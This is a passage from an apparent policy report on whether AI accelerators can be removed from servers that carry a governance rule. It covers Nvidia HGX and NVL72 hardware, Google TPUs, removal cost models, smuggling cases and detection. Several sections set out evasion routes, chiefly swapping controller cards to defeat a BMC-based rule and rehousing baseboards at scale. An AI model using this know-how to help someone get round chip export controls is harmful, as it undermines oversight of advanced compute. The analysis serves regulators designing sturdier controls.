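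The ConnectX-7 could in principle hold a rule, since the host cannot configure NVLink without it. But under Lenovo's instructions for the B200 board, technicians remove a ConnectX-7 card along with the HMC card and reuse both. If this is the same device, it has the same weakness as the HMC. Lenovo's *Remove the HMC card* shows that the HMC is also removable in at least one other Lenovo design.

The B300 brought a more promising change for regulators. Earlier HGX servers had their cluster network adapters in the host, so a governed adapter would stay behind with the BMC when the baseboard was moved. In that generation, Nvidia integrated ConnectX-8 network adapters into the HGX platform, according to ServeTheHome's *Aivres NVIDIA Vera Rubin at its NVIDIA GTC 2026 Booth*. Cables still connected the adapters to ports on the front of the chassis. On the Rubin board, the ports are built in too.

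A rule built into these adapters would move with the baseboard and could monitor or limit the traffic of a large training run. It would have less effect on a single board running a trained model, which hardly needs a fast network. An owner might also avoid the rule by installing ordinary adapters in the new host and sending traffic through them, though probably more slowly. As with the HMC, Nvidia would have to supply the rule, because Nvidia makes both the adapters and their firmware.

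Rubin boards will be harder to house. A coolant manifold, the pipework that distributes liquid to the modules, runs through the middle of the board, and an air-cooled H100 chassis cannot supply it with liquid. Nvidia has also turned the layout of the GPUs around, for the first time since the P100 generation of 2016. Some of the new servers also need special power. ASRock Rack's *NVIDIA HGX Rubin Servers* describes one that is fully liquid-cooled, about nine centimetres high, and powered from a 54-volt busbar in the rack.

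These requirements rule out improvised hosts and older data centers, but they do not limit a Rubin board to one server. Aivres and Gigabyte have shown Rubin NVL8 servers, and Aivres has a version that combines air and liquid cooling for sites that cannot cool everything with liquid. Buyers can pair the board with ordinary x86 processors or with Nvidia's Vera CPU. The Vera motherboard that ServeTheHome saw at Gigabyte's booth uses connectors common to many HGX systems. An owner with a legitimate Rubin installation will already have the coolant and power that a second chassis needs.

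Some eight-GPU systems are also starting to be sold only as part of a complete rack. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-222GS-NB3OT-ALC*, a liquid-cooled HGX B300 server that draws power from the rack's busbar, comes only with the rack and on-site service. A buyer cannot order a single server as a spare host, although the baseboard inside is still a separate part.

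## Rack-scale systems with fixed compute boards

In Nvidia's NVL72 systems, the GPUs share circuit boards with the CPUs that run them, whereas an HGX baseboard is separate from its host. This makes a single GPU much harder to use elsewhere, because the owner has to take the CPUs along or desolder the chips. The management controller, however, is on a plug-in module, so an owner can replace it without moving the GPUs.

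### Power, cooling and NVLink from the rack

The first of these systems, the GB200 NVL72, holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray is a flat metal drawer holding two boards. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300*, each board has two Blackwell GPUs and one Nvidia-designed Grace CPU. A diagram in Norton's *Case Study* (2025) shows a direct link, called NVLink-C2C, between each GPU and its CPU. The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout with newer GPUs.

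A typical eight-GPU server has its own power supplies and fans. An NVL72 tray depends on the rack for most of this, through connectors at the back that engage when a technician slides the tray in:

- Power comes from a busbar at about 50 volts. Nvidia designed the bar to carry twice as much current as the existing standard allowed.
- Coolant comes from a manifold, in a rack that produces about 120 kilowatts of heat. Liquid removes roughly 85% of the heat from a GB200 or GB300 tray, and air removes the rest.
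- NVLink runs through four cartridges at the back of the rack. Their 5,000 or more copper cables connect every GPU to the switch trays.

Each GPU has the same NVLink speed as on an HGX B200 board, 900 gigabytes per second each way. A 400-gigabit Ethernet connection carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, so an owner who separates the trays and has to connect them with ordinary network cables loses most of that speed.

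The newest generation is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Electronics360's *Computex 2026* (2026) reported in June that it had entered full production, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* gave autumn as the launch date. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that a rack draws up to 220 kilowatts. The trays have no fans, and even the busbar needs liquid cooling.

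Liquid cooling still leaves operators some choice of building. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes Catalina, Meta's own version of the GB200 system. In older data centers, Meta puts extra cabinets next to the racks to cool the liquid with air, so the racks do not need a water supply from the building. Vera Rubin accepts coolant as warm as 45°C, which lets some operators do without refrigeration.

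### Soldered chips and finished trays

The GPUs in the GB200 are soldered to the board, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra “B300” AI GPUs For GB300 Servers* (2024). The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly described a single board, called Bianca, that Nvidia supplied complete with GPUs, CPU, memory and power circuits.

Nvidia planned to change this for the GB300. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that the GPU would be on a separate SXM module and that customers would buy many of the board's other parts themselves. The module would have made the GPU about as easy to remove as one on an HGX baseboard. But Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's Recent Switch To The Bianca Compute Board From Cordelia For GB300* that Nvidia had dropped the modular board, called Cordelia, and gone back to Bianca. Wccftech, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, blamed problems with a new type of memory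 and a tight product schedule. Descriptions of the GB300 with socketed GPUs probably refer to the abandoned design.

These are trade reports, but the repair manuals are consistent with them. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for the GB300 NVL72 covers the compute tray, the switch tray and the cable cartridges, but lists no procedure for replacing a single GPU. Lenovo does tell technicians how to remove the GPU modules from its eight-GPU B200 server. Nvidia (2025) is stricter with its own DGX GB200 racks. Customers may replace only power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives, and must contact Nvidia about anything else.

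Vera Rubin again has two GPUs and a CPU on each board. Chu and colleagues describe sockets for the CPU's memory but none for the GPUs, so the GPUs are probably soldered too.

It is less clear whether Nvidia now sells finished trays. Tom's Hardware relayed an unofficial J.P. Morgan report that Nvidia would ship complete Vera Rubin trays, leaving server makers with little to design. According to the later account by Chu and colleagues, Nvidia controls the design, and three contract manufacturers (Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron) can build the trays on automated lines. Smaller server makers either order trays from these three or assemble their own by hand. With Blackwell, many companies bought boards from Nvidia and built trays around them.

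The number of tray makers matters more to a regulator than which company is the seller. Most owners can't use a board without a tray, and empty trays should be easier to track if they come mainly from three companies.

### Which moves remain possible

The table covers NVL72 systems. The BMC is inside the compute tray, so it travels with any tray that an owner moves whole.

| What the owner moves | Tray's BMC | What the GPUs lose | Public evidence |
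|---|---|---|---|
| A full rack | Travels along | Nothing | Makers deliver complete racks |
| A tray, to another NVL72 rack | Travels along | Nothing, if the rack has a free position | Tray replacement is a normal repair |
| A tray, to run alone | Travels along | All NVLink connections | None known |
| A compute board, to another tray | Stays behind | Nothing, if the new tray is in a working rack | Several companies built trays for the same board |
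| A desoldered GPU | Stays behind | CPU, power circuits and NVLink | None known |

Lenovo confirms that the NVLink network of a GB300 system ends at the rack, so moving a full rack breaks no NVLink connections. Moving a tray between racks is also fairly easy, because Nvidia publishes common standards for trays and racks so that its partners can mix them. But neither move removes a rule in the tray's BMC.

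Running a tray outside its rack takes a power supply of about 50 volts and a cooling loop. The two boards in a Blackwell tray draw about 3 kilowatts each, and those in a Vera Rubin tray draw about 4.8 kilowatts each. Norton's diagram shows all of the GPUs' NVLink connections leaving through the back of the tray, so without the rack the tray's four GPUs lose NVLink to one another. Data moving between the boards would have to pass between the CPUs, at about 150 gigabytes per second.

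That would slow training greatly, but the tray could still run very large models. Four GB300 GPUs have 288 GB of memory each, or 1,152 GB together. A trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, so it would just fit.

The GPUs in a GB200 compute tray might not start outside the rack. Nvidia says its Fabric Manager software runs on the host in an HGX server but on the switch trays in the DGX GB200, so a compute tray on its own would have neither the switches nor Fabric Manager. An H100 can work alone once an administrator disables its NVLink connections, and a GB200 may be able to as well, but there appears to be no public test of a compute tray on its own.

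Moving a compute board to another tray is the most useful option for an owner who wants to leave the BMC behind, because the GPUs keep their CPU and the new tray can go into an ordinary NVL72 rack. Vera Rubin may make this easier, because Nvidia replaced the cables inside the tray, which were often damaged during assembly, with a central circuit board that the boards plug into. Nvidia says this cut tray assembly from two hours to five minutes. Each compute board also leaves the factory with its cold plate attached, so nobody has to expose the chips to move it. The owner still needs an empty tray, or one whose boards have failed.

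Desoldering is the only way to separate a single GPU from its CPU. The high-bandwidth memory would come off with the GPU because they share a package, but the power circuits would stay on the old board. A Blackwell GPU draws 1,000 to 1,400 watts at around one volt, so the new board would have to deliver more than a thousand amperes within millimetres of the chip. Heating the package enough to melt its solder could also easily ruin it, because large packages can warp. Nvidia added a metal stiffener to Rubin's package to prevent warping.

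Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs on SXM modules for HGX servers, so the chip design can work with an ordinary host. It is not public whether a GPU taken from a GB200 board would fit the circuit board of such a module, or run its firmware. Even if it did, the workshop would need a supply of bare module boards. Moving GPUs to new boards is a poor plan for anyone with thousands of them, compared with exchanging a tray or a controller.

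### Grace Hopper machines on desks

The closest documented case involves Grace Hopper, an earlier product that pairs one Grace CPU with one Hopper GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Dev gambles on 'obviously fake' $8K Grace Hopper system* describes how the developer David Noel Ng bought a second-hand server with two of these pairs for about a tenth of its estimated $80,000 value. Someone had already converted it from liquid to air cooling. It ran from a 48-volt supply, did not fit a rack, and was dusty, hot and very loud.

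Ng cleaned the machine and built a new cooling system from four consumer liquid coolers, custom copper parts and 3D-printed pieces. He also repaired some of the electronics under a microscope. The finished machine runs models with 235 billion parameters at his home. This is good evidence that an owner can replace data-center power and cooling with improvised equipment. But each GPU stayed with its original CPU, and unlike an NVL72 tray, the machine had never depended on a rack-wide NVLink network.

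Companies sell similar machines ready-made. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's first CPU+GPU chips come to AI workstation desktop PCs* reported Grace Hopper workstations from $41,500. Nvidia's own deskside computer, the DGX Station, uses what Nvidia's *Start Building AI on DGX Station* calls a GB300 "Desktop Superchip". A GB300 GPU can therefore work without a rack when Nvidia designs the board and firmware for it. A buyer who needs only one can order a DGX Station instead of an NVL72.

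### Exchanging the controller instead

The weak point of an NVL72 tray may be the BMC rather than the GPU. In many older servers, the BMC is soldered to the motherboard. The Open Compute Project's Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard moves it to a small plug-in card, together with the chips that check the server's firmware. EEJournal's *AI-Based Cybersecurity for Next-Generation Data Center Servers* explains that this lets operators who need better security exchange the card and keep the motherboard. Without the card, a serious flaw could force a company to replace tens of thousands of motherboards.

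Petrie and Aarne note that the NVL72 mostly follows this standard. Nvidia made the card about 10% smaller but kept the same electrical connections. An operator could therefore do their proposed retrofit by swapping one card per tray.

An owner could reverse the exchange just as easily. Each retrofit would also leave behind a working controller card without the rule, so converting 1,000 racks would produce 18,000 spares. The scheme would have to collect or destroy them, and even then an owner might buy more from a repair dealer.

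Meta has shown that a different controller works. In Catalina, it leaves out Nvidia's BMC board and puts the BMC on a DC-SCM of its own design, as Arnold and Bowman explain. Meta developed the system with Nvidia, so an outsider might find this harder. But large cloud companies usually have their own management modules, according to Chu and colleagues. In Vera Rubin trays, Nvidia lets customers change only the management module, the power delivery module and the BlueField-4 network processor. A regulator might put a rule in the management module or the network processor without Nvidia's help.

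An owner who removes the card has to replace it with one that does the same work, because the BMC helps control when the main processor may start. An unmodified card from an identical tray would work unless something in the tray checks for an approved one. Nvidia treats this swap as routine on another product, and the *DGX B300 Service Manual* includes a procedure for replacing the DC-SCM. The stricter rules for DGX GB200 racks are terms of service and do not physically prevent the swap.

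Replacing the controller defeats the rule, although it is not strictly an escape. It also takes much less work than moving hardware. One controller card covers four GPUs, so an owner with 10,000 GPUs would replace 2,500 cards and would not need new servers, cooling or another building. The GPUs would keep their full NVLink speed.

A regulator has three ways to make this harder:

- **Use the HMC.** Meta's tray has a host management controller as well as the DC-SCM, and a rule there would survive an exchange of the DC-SCM. The HMC may be removable too. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* lists it as a separate part in a tray with a related four-GPU board, the GB200-NVL4.
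- **Use the switch trays.** Each has its own BMC and runs the software that sets up NVLink. A governed switch tray could refuse to connect GPUs whose controllers had changed. Nvidia supplied the switch trays for the GB200, so it could control spare ones better than it can control management cards. This would hinder large training runs, but not a tray that runs a model by itself.
- **Enclose the tray.** Petrie and Aarne suggest that a secure enclosure could surround several accelerators in a tray, or a whole rack. Soldered GPUs suit this approach because technicians already exchange whole trays when a GPU fails. Drives and network parts would have to stay outside the enclosure, or operators would have to open it for minor repairs.

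### Google's TPUs and the protection of custody

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) show a different way to keep accelerators in place. For years, Google designed these chips for its own data centers and let outsiders use them only through its cloud service. Customers had no physical access to the TPUs, so it made no difference whether the chips were soldered or how easily their controllers could be removed.

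Google's custody of its TPUs also kept ungoverned hosts scarce. Only Google had machines built to run TPUs, so a stolen one would have been of little use. But custody restrains only the customers, as with any rented accelerator. Google could still move its own TPUs, so a government that wants to restrict Google needs inspections or restrictions enforced by the hardware.

This protection is weakening as Google starts to sell the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported the first sales to outside customers. In July, Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, described a growing hardware business, although Google still kept most TPUs for itself. Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud in 2027, according to Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. In November,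 LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) reported that Google aimed its two newest TPU models more at private data centers than at the cloud.

The chip also works with more than one kind of host. The TPU 8t normally works with Google's own Axion CPU, but TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that the new TPU 8tx combines the same TPU silicon with an AMD processor, probably because Google's security software for confidential work runs only on x86 chips.

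A few large buyers such as Meta and Oracle are still easy for a government to find and inspect. If Google later sells to hundreds of companies, each sale will add a custodian and a machine that can run a TPU from somewhere else. Google still designs the chips and their firmware, so it could build a rule into the next generation before the chips leave its custody.

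## What removal costs per accelerator and at cluster scale

Moving accelerators on their baseboards probably costs between a tenth and a quarter of the accelerators' price. Moving modules individually can cost more than half their price, mainly because they train large models more slowly without NVLink. Buyers under export restrictions pay several times the US price, so the same work costs a much smaller share of what they paid for the accelerators. These are rough estimates, since nobody appears to have published the cost of an actual move.

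### A simple cost model

The extra cost per accelerator is roughly

(H + L)/n + fP + (1 − t)P

where

- H is the price of the replacement host, including any carrier boards, power supply and cooling it needs;
- L is the cost of the labour to fill one host and test it;
- n is the number of accelerators in each host;
- f is the fraction of accelerators that the move ruins;
- t is the share of its former throughput (work done per hour) that an accelerator keeps in the new host;
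- P is the price of one accelerator.

The formula divides the cost of the host and labour among the accelerators, then adds the expected cost of breakage and the value of lost speed. It treats an accelerator that runs at 60% of its old speed as having lost 40% of its value.

Suppose that moving a whole HGX baseboard requires $2,000 of labour and a $50,000 chassis that has processors and memory but no accelerators, and that 1% of the modules break. The board keeps its NVLink connections, so t is 1. If each of the eight modules is worth $30,000, the cost per module is $52,000/8 + $300 = $6,800, or 23% of the module's price. The table compares this with other moves, using the same $30,000 accelerator. All inputs are illustrative.

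| Move | H | L | n | f | t | Cost per accelerator | Share of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe cards to a workstation | $10,000 | $200 | 4 | 0.5% | 1 | $2,700 | 9% |
| Whole HGX baseboard | $50,000 | $2,000 | 8 | 1% | 1 | $6,800 | 23% |
| Single modules, training a large model | $14,000 | $2,000 | 4 | 5% | 0.6 | $17,500 | 58% |
| Single modules, work that needs no fast interconnect | $14,000 | $2,000 | 4 | 5% | 1 | $5,500 | 18% |
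| New controller card in an NVL72 tray | $500 | $100 | 4 | 0% | 1 | $150 | 0.5% |

The table includes replacing the controller because an owner would compare it with the other options, and it is much cheaper than any of them. Even if the card cost ten times as much, the swap would cost $1,275 per GPU.

For single modules, lost speed accounts for $12,000 of the $17,500 cost. This assumes a t of 0.6, which is close to the interconnect calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters, whose training steps took about 80% longer over PCIe. The smaller model's steps took only 18% longer, which corresponds to a t of about 0.85 and a total cost of $10,000. For running finished models that fit on one module, rehousing single modules costs slightly less than rehousing a whole baseboard.

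The formula understates the cost of slow modules if the owner has a fixed amount of work to finish. At a t of 0.6, five modules do the work of three at full speed, and the extra two also need hosts. Each module costs $30,000 plus $5,500 to rehouse, so the capacity of one full-speed module costs $35,500/0.6, or about $59,200. That is nearly twice the price of an accelerator in its original server. Large training runs are therefore the only use for which moving single modules is poor value, and an owner planning one would move the whole baseboard instead.

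The new host accounts for most of the cost of moving a baseboard. If an empty chassis cost $100,000 instead of $50,000, the move would cost $13,050 per module, or 44% of its price. But the owner may be able to reuse the old server's CPUs, memory and network cards, which usually fit a chassis of the same model. If those parts make up $30,000 of the $50,000, reusing them cuts the cost to $3,050 per module, about 10% of its price. The owner would have to leave behind any part that carries the rule, such as a governed network card. Stripping the old server also makes the removal more obvious to anyone who later opens it.

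Downtime adds little to the cost of removal for a single server. A $30,000 accelerator that depreciates evenly over four years loses about $20 of value a day, so a week out of service costs around $140.

### What accelerators and hosts cost in 2026

The $30,000 figure is low for the newest hardware. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that servers there sell for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, which would put the US price at about $570,000 to $680,000. A B300 server holds eight GPUs. If everything except the GPUs is worth $50,000, each GPU costs roughly $65,000 to $80,000 in the United States and about $420,000 at the top Chinese price.

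The next table puts these prices into the model and leaves the other inputs as they were.

| Move | P = $30,000 | P = $70,000 (US, B300) | P = $420,000 (China, B300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole HGX baseboard | $6,800 (23%) | $7,200 (10%) | $10,700 (3%) |
| Single modules, training a large model | $17,500 (58%) | $35,500 (51%) | $193,000 (46%) |
| Single modules, no fast interconnect | $5,500 (18%) | $7,500 (11%) | $25,000 (6%) |

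The host and labour cost the same whatever the accelerator's price, but the costs of breakage and lost speed rise with it. An owner of very expensive modules would therefore spend more on a careful crew and a good chassis than the model assumes, and would be even less willing to give up NVLink.

At the top Chinese price, an owner could pay over $700,000 for an empty chassis before the cost of moving a baseboard reached 23% of the modules' value. That chassis price is more than a complete B300 server costs in the United States. A regulator therefore can't rely on high chassis prices to stop such an owner and needs chassis to be unavailable.

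It is hard to say how typical the $3.4 million price is. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about 32 Super Micro servers in the western city of Qingyang. Their owner had borrowed $30 million to buy them, or about $940,000 per server. The loan may have covered only part of the purchase, so each server could have cost more than that, though possibly still well below $3.4 million.

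The rent in the same documents was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the US rate. The Chinese AI company Moonshot, named as the customer, disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. If the figures are right, the US rate would be about $450,000 per server, and the premium for having the servers in China would be almost $200,000 per GPU. Moving a B300 baseboard to another chassis would cost about 5% of that premium.

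This comparison matters more than the share of P because an owner weighs the cost of removal against the gain from escaping the rule. The Chinese premium is only a loose guide to that gain, since it also reflects the cost of smuggling, the risk of losing the goods, and the lack of a warranty. But it shows that some buyers will pay far more to get around a restriction than a change of chassis would cost.

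Older accelerators are worth too little to justify buying a new chassis. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If such a server has eight GPUs, each is worth at most about $10,000, so an owner would look for a used chassis rather than pay $50,000 for a new one. A complete A100 server cost about $27,000 before the increase, so a used chassis without its GPUs must have been worth less than that.

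The price rise followed a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. Stricter border controls make accelerators that have already crossed the border more valuable, which increases the incentive to remove them from their servers to escape server-level rules. A government that uses both should expect border controls to weaken the server-level rules.

There appears to be no public price for an empty HGX chassis, so H is the least certain input for the most important move. A government could find out the price by asking several server makers for quotes, and would also learn whether they are willing to sell a chassis without a baseboard, and to whom.

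### What repair shops can already do

The values of f and L depend on how many people have the necessary skills. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found many such people in China. Its reporters visited Hong Kong, Shenzhen and several other cities and met independent repair shops that work on restricted GPUs. These shops salvage valuable chips from dead circuit boards and rebuild cards by hand, sometimes with more memory than any version Nvidia sells. Many are ordinary repair businesses that don't regard themselves as part of a black market.

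One person they met thought it was not difficult to desolder a GPU and "reball" it, which means replacing the grid of solder balls that connects the chip to its board. Reballing is much harder than unplugging an SXM module or lifting out a baseboard. A shop that reballs GPUs routinely should therefore be able to move modules with few losses, and once it has practised on a particular model, 5% is probably too high for f.

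The memory upgrades are weaker evidence about the most powerful accelerators. Shops can do them on cards that have separate memory chips around the GPU, but the memory in an H100 or a B300 is inside the same package as the GPU, so a shop can't swap it this way. Skill with graphics cards also doesn't show that anyone can desolder the larger GPU package from an NVL72 board without ruining it.

Gamers Nexus also describes a smuggler who drove around several western US states with a GPU testing rig in a Toyota Prius. Presumably he tested cards, since a 700-watt module would be awkward to power and cool in a car. Another person in the United States bought graphics cards, stripped them, and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies. So traders already separate accelerators from the equipment around them when they have a reason to, and they can do it profitably.

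A repair shop also needs working hosts to test its repairs, so it probably already has some ungoverned ones that an owner could use. Its dead boards are a source of spare parts, which might include the HMC cards and baseboards an owner would need to remove a rule in the HMC. A scheme to control spare parts would have to reach these shops, most of which deal with Nvidia only through its discarded products.

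### Why smugglers move whole servers

In several 2026 cases, restricted accelerators reached places where US rules do not allow them. In each case where the hardware's form is known, it travelled as complete servers or racks.

On 15 October, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another, with papers that described them as electric components. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. Malaysia has required permits for such shipments since 2025, even when they only pass through the country.

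An earlier seizure in June involved 72 servers. They were falsely labelled "computer components" and were worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total for cases linked to the syndicate at $25 million. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each and the June servers about $180,000, so the two shipments probably contained different models.

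Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports another case, in which the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 GPUs, as many as four ordinary servers would hold, through monitoring systems connected to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that Lava could not tell where the GPUs were. The find therefore reveals little about how they got there.

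The largest machine is a GB300 NVL72 rack. Documents filed with Chinese regulators in November listed its serial number and placed it in a Shanghai data center, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. A rack is two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

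Three days after Bloomberg's report, the server maker Gigabyte said it had matched the serial number to a system it shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) adds that Gigabyte does not know how the system reached China. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer some smaller shipments. It requires customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers.

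Smugglers have no reason to remove accelerators from today's servers, which enforce no rule on them, so these cases don't show that removal is hard. A complete server works on arrival, and the buyer doesn't have to find a chassis. The owner of the 32 servers in Qingyang was, according to Stan, a drone distributor that had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Neither business sounds likely to have a workshop for rehousing GPU modules.

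The cases may also overstate how much of the trade is in whole servers. A server is bulky, has a serial number that its maker can look up, and shows up on a network when turned on. A box of loose modules is easier to hide, so customs officers and journalists would find fewer of them even if many were being shipped.

If governments did put a rule in the server, somebody would have to remove the accelerators or replace the controller, either before shipment or after arrival. Traders in drinks and drones would need a specialist for this, who would take a share of the profit. Premiums as large as those in Qingyang would leave plenty for both.

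The diversion cases are better evidence about supply and logistics. Smugglers can evidently move heavy equipment across borders, and buyers in China have buildings that can at least house an NVL72 rack. Stan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have got through, while Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Both can be true, because 200,000 GPUs would be a small share of Nvidia's sales but would fill 25,000 eight-GPU servers.

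New supply can also appear suddenly. In November, the United States restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. Thousands of B300s then went up for sale, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. The trader GPU Mart attributed the surge to the new rule, and a vendor in Shenzhen spoke of selling to Russians and Iranians as well. A server-level rule could have a similar effect if owners who bought accelerators for a use it forbids sell them to people better able to remove them from their servers.

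### From eight accelerators to ten thousand

Moving a thousand baseboards requires suppliers, a schedule and paid staff, whereas moving one is a repair job. The next table uses the illustrative inputs for the HGX baseboard. The last row applies only to owners who move single modules, and includes an assumed cost of $1 million to design a carrier board.

| | 8 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators |
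|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboards and chassis | 1 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Cost of chassis | $50,000 | $6.25 million | $62.5 million |
| Labour | $2,000 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Modules ruined at 1% | Probably none | 10 | 100 |
| Power for Hopper baseboards alone | 6.9 kW | 860 kW | 8.6 MW |
| Carrier-board design, per module | $125,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

An owner with a few single modules has to wait until somebody sells a finished adapter. A large owner could commission a carrier board, or even a new chassis designed around the baseboard. If the chassis design cost $5 million, it would add $500 per accelerator in a cluster of 10,000, and the owner would no longer depend on established server makers for empty chassis.

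Most other difficulties grow with the size of the cluster. An owner might find one spare chassis through a repair dealer, but finding 1,250 of the right model, with matching cables, fans and firmware, probably takes a server maker's cooperation. Malaysian customs seized one-seventeenth as many machines in June. The cost model uses a constant price for H, but a buyer on this scale would drive the price up or run out of sellers.

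Empty chassis might be easy to ship, because export rules for AI hardware mainly target the chips, and a chassis without a baseboard contains none. A government that relies on a server-level rule would have to start tracking equipment it has had little reason to track.

Labour is affordable for a cluster of any size, but the work takes time. If a crew of three can move and test two baseboards a day, ten crews need about three months to move and test 1,250 baseboards. An owner who shut down the whole cluster for 90 days would lose about $1,850 per accelerator, based on the value of $20 a day used earlier. Moving the boards in batches avoids most of this loss, though a large training run may have to stop or continue on fewer accelerators.

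The owner also needs spares. At a 1% loss rate, 100 modules fail in the move, and some of the new chassis will have faulty fans or power supplies. Owners normally send broken parts to the manufacturer, but a warranty claim might reveal the removal, so the owner has to keep a stock of parts or use an independent repair shop.

Exposure is probably the most serious drawback of scale, and the model leaves it out. Thirty technicians, the chassis supplier and the people who run the building would all know about the removal. An owner of thousands of accelerators also often needs credit, unlike someone who can pay cash for one server, and loans leave records. Both the rack in Shanghai and the servers in Qingyang came to light through financing documents, because the companies had offered the hardware as security for loans and lenders want to know exactly what they can seize. According to TechSpot,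 Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI equipment pledged as collateral, much of it at the same Shanghai site.

A large cluster is also hard to hide. The baseboards in the 10,000-accelerator example would draw 8.6 megawatts before counting CPUs, fans and cooling. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, and that electricity use gives a rough measure of the computing inside, although it can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation. These methods help when an owner moves the accelerators to a secret site, but they are of little use when the accelerators only change chassis in the same declared building, because heat and electricity use stay about the same.

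### Hobbyists, companies and states

Ansari sorts potential attackers of a governance mechanism into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting, and would mostly look for flaws in firmware and software. Well-resourced groups outside government could also attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks a licence. States have laboratories that can cut open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari argues that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers and leave detectable evidence if a state cheats.

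The tiers describe attacks on mechanisms inside the chip, so they fit removal poorly. Ansari finds it reassuring that laboratory attacks do not scale, since even a state could hardly edit thousands of chips one by one. But a company's own technicians can move baseboards without a laboratory, using a lift and a service manual, and the work gets easier with repetition. A server-level rule therefore lacks the main protection that an on-chip rule has against large-scale evasion. For removal, attackers in different tiers differ in how many hosts they can get and how much they fear being caught.

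Ansari's scheme leaves out hobbyists, who have provided most of the public evidence on single modules. They own a few accelerators, usually old ones, and count their own labour as free. Some V100 buyers spent as much on the adapter as on the module and still paid less than the price of a genuine card. So a high share of P does not stop anyone who has no cheaper way to get the same performance. Few governance rules would need to cover hobbyists, but they publish what they learn, and others can use the same adapters.

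A company has more to lose, because it can be fined and its suppliers can cut it off. Gigabyte said it would stop shipments immediately if it found that its Malaysian customer had broken their agreement. Nvidia said that the firms in the Qingyang deal were not its customers and would get no support. Losing its supplier could cost a cloud company that buys new accelerators every year far more than any chassis, though that risk wouldn't deter a shell company that exists for one deal.

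The model can include the risk of punishment. Let V be the value of escaping the rule, C the cost of removal, q the chance of being caught, and F the penalty, all per accelerator. Removal then pays if

V > C + qF

Suppose escaping the rule is worth $50,000 per accelerator and moving a B300 baseboard costs $7,200 per GPU. If the only penalty is losing the $70,000 accelerator, removal is unprofitable only when the chance of being caught exceeds 61%. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $428,000, about six times the price of the GPU. Doubling the cost of removal to $14,400 would lower that figure only to $356,000. A government would usually gain more from improving its chance of catching the owner than from making servers harder to take apart.

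States differ from companies mainly in what they can order others to do. A government could have a domestic manufacturer build chassis or carrier boards in any volume it needed, and could protect everyone involved from prosecution. Cost would not deter it, since moving 100,000 modules on their baseboards at $6,800 each comes to $680 million, compared with $3 billion for the modules themselves. The number of people and sites involved matters only to a state that wants to keep the removal secret. A state that openly withdraws from an agreement could rehouse its accelerators within months, and a rule in the old servers would delay it by about as long as its factories took to deliver new servers.

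## Detecting removal and disabling a removed accelerator

A regulator can detect that an accelerator has been removed from its server, or make sure it doesn't work elsewhere. Detection is cheaper and possible with today's hardware, but the accelerator keeps computing until somebody acts. Disabling it requires either a physical barrier that reacts to tampering or an accelerator that stops working unless it regularly receives permission. Neither appears to exist yet for the leading AI accelerators.

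### What a missing accelerator looks like

A governed BMC can regularly check which accelerators are in its server by reading their serial numbers and requesting attestation. Ansari notes that even the older H100 can produce signed reports as part of its confidential computing functions, although NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service does not verify them.

Several innocent events look much like removal to a BMC:

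| What the BMC observes | Innocent explanation | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A serial number but no signature | The main chip has failed | An inspection, or a repair record |
| No serial number and no signature | Technicians took the unit out for repair, or it has lost power | A receipt from the repairer |
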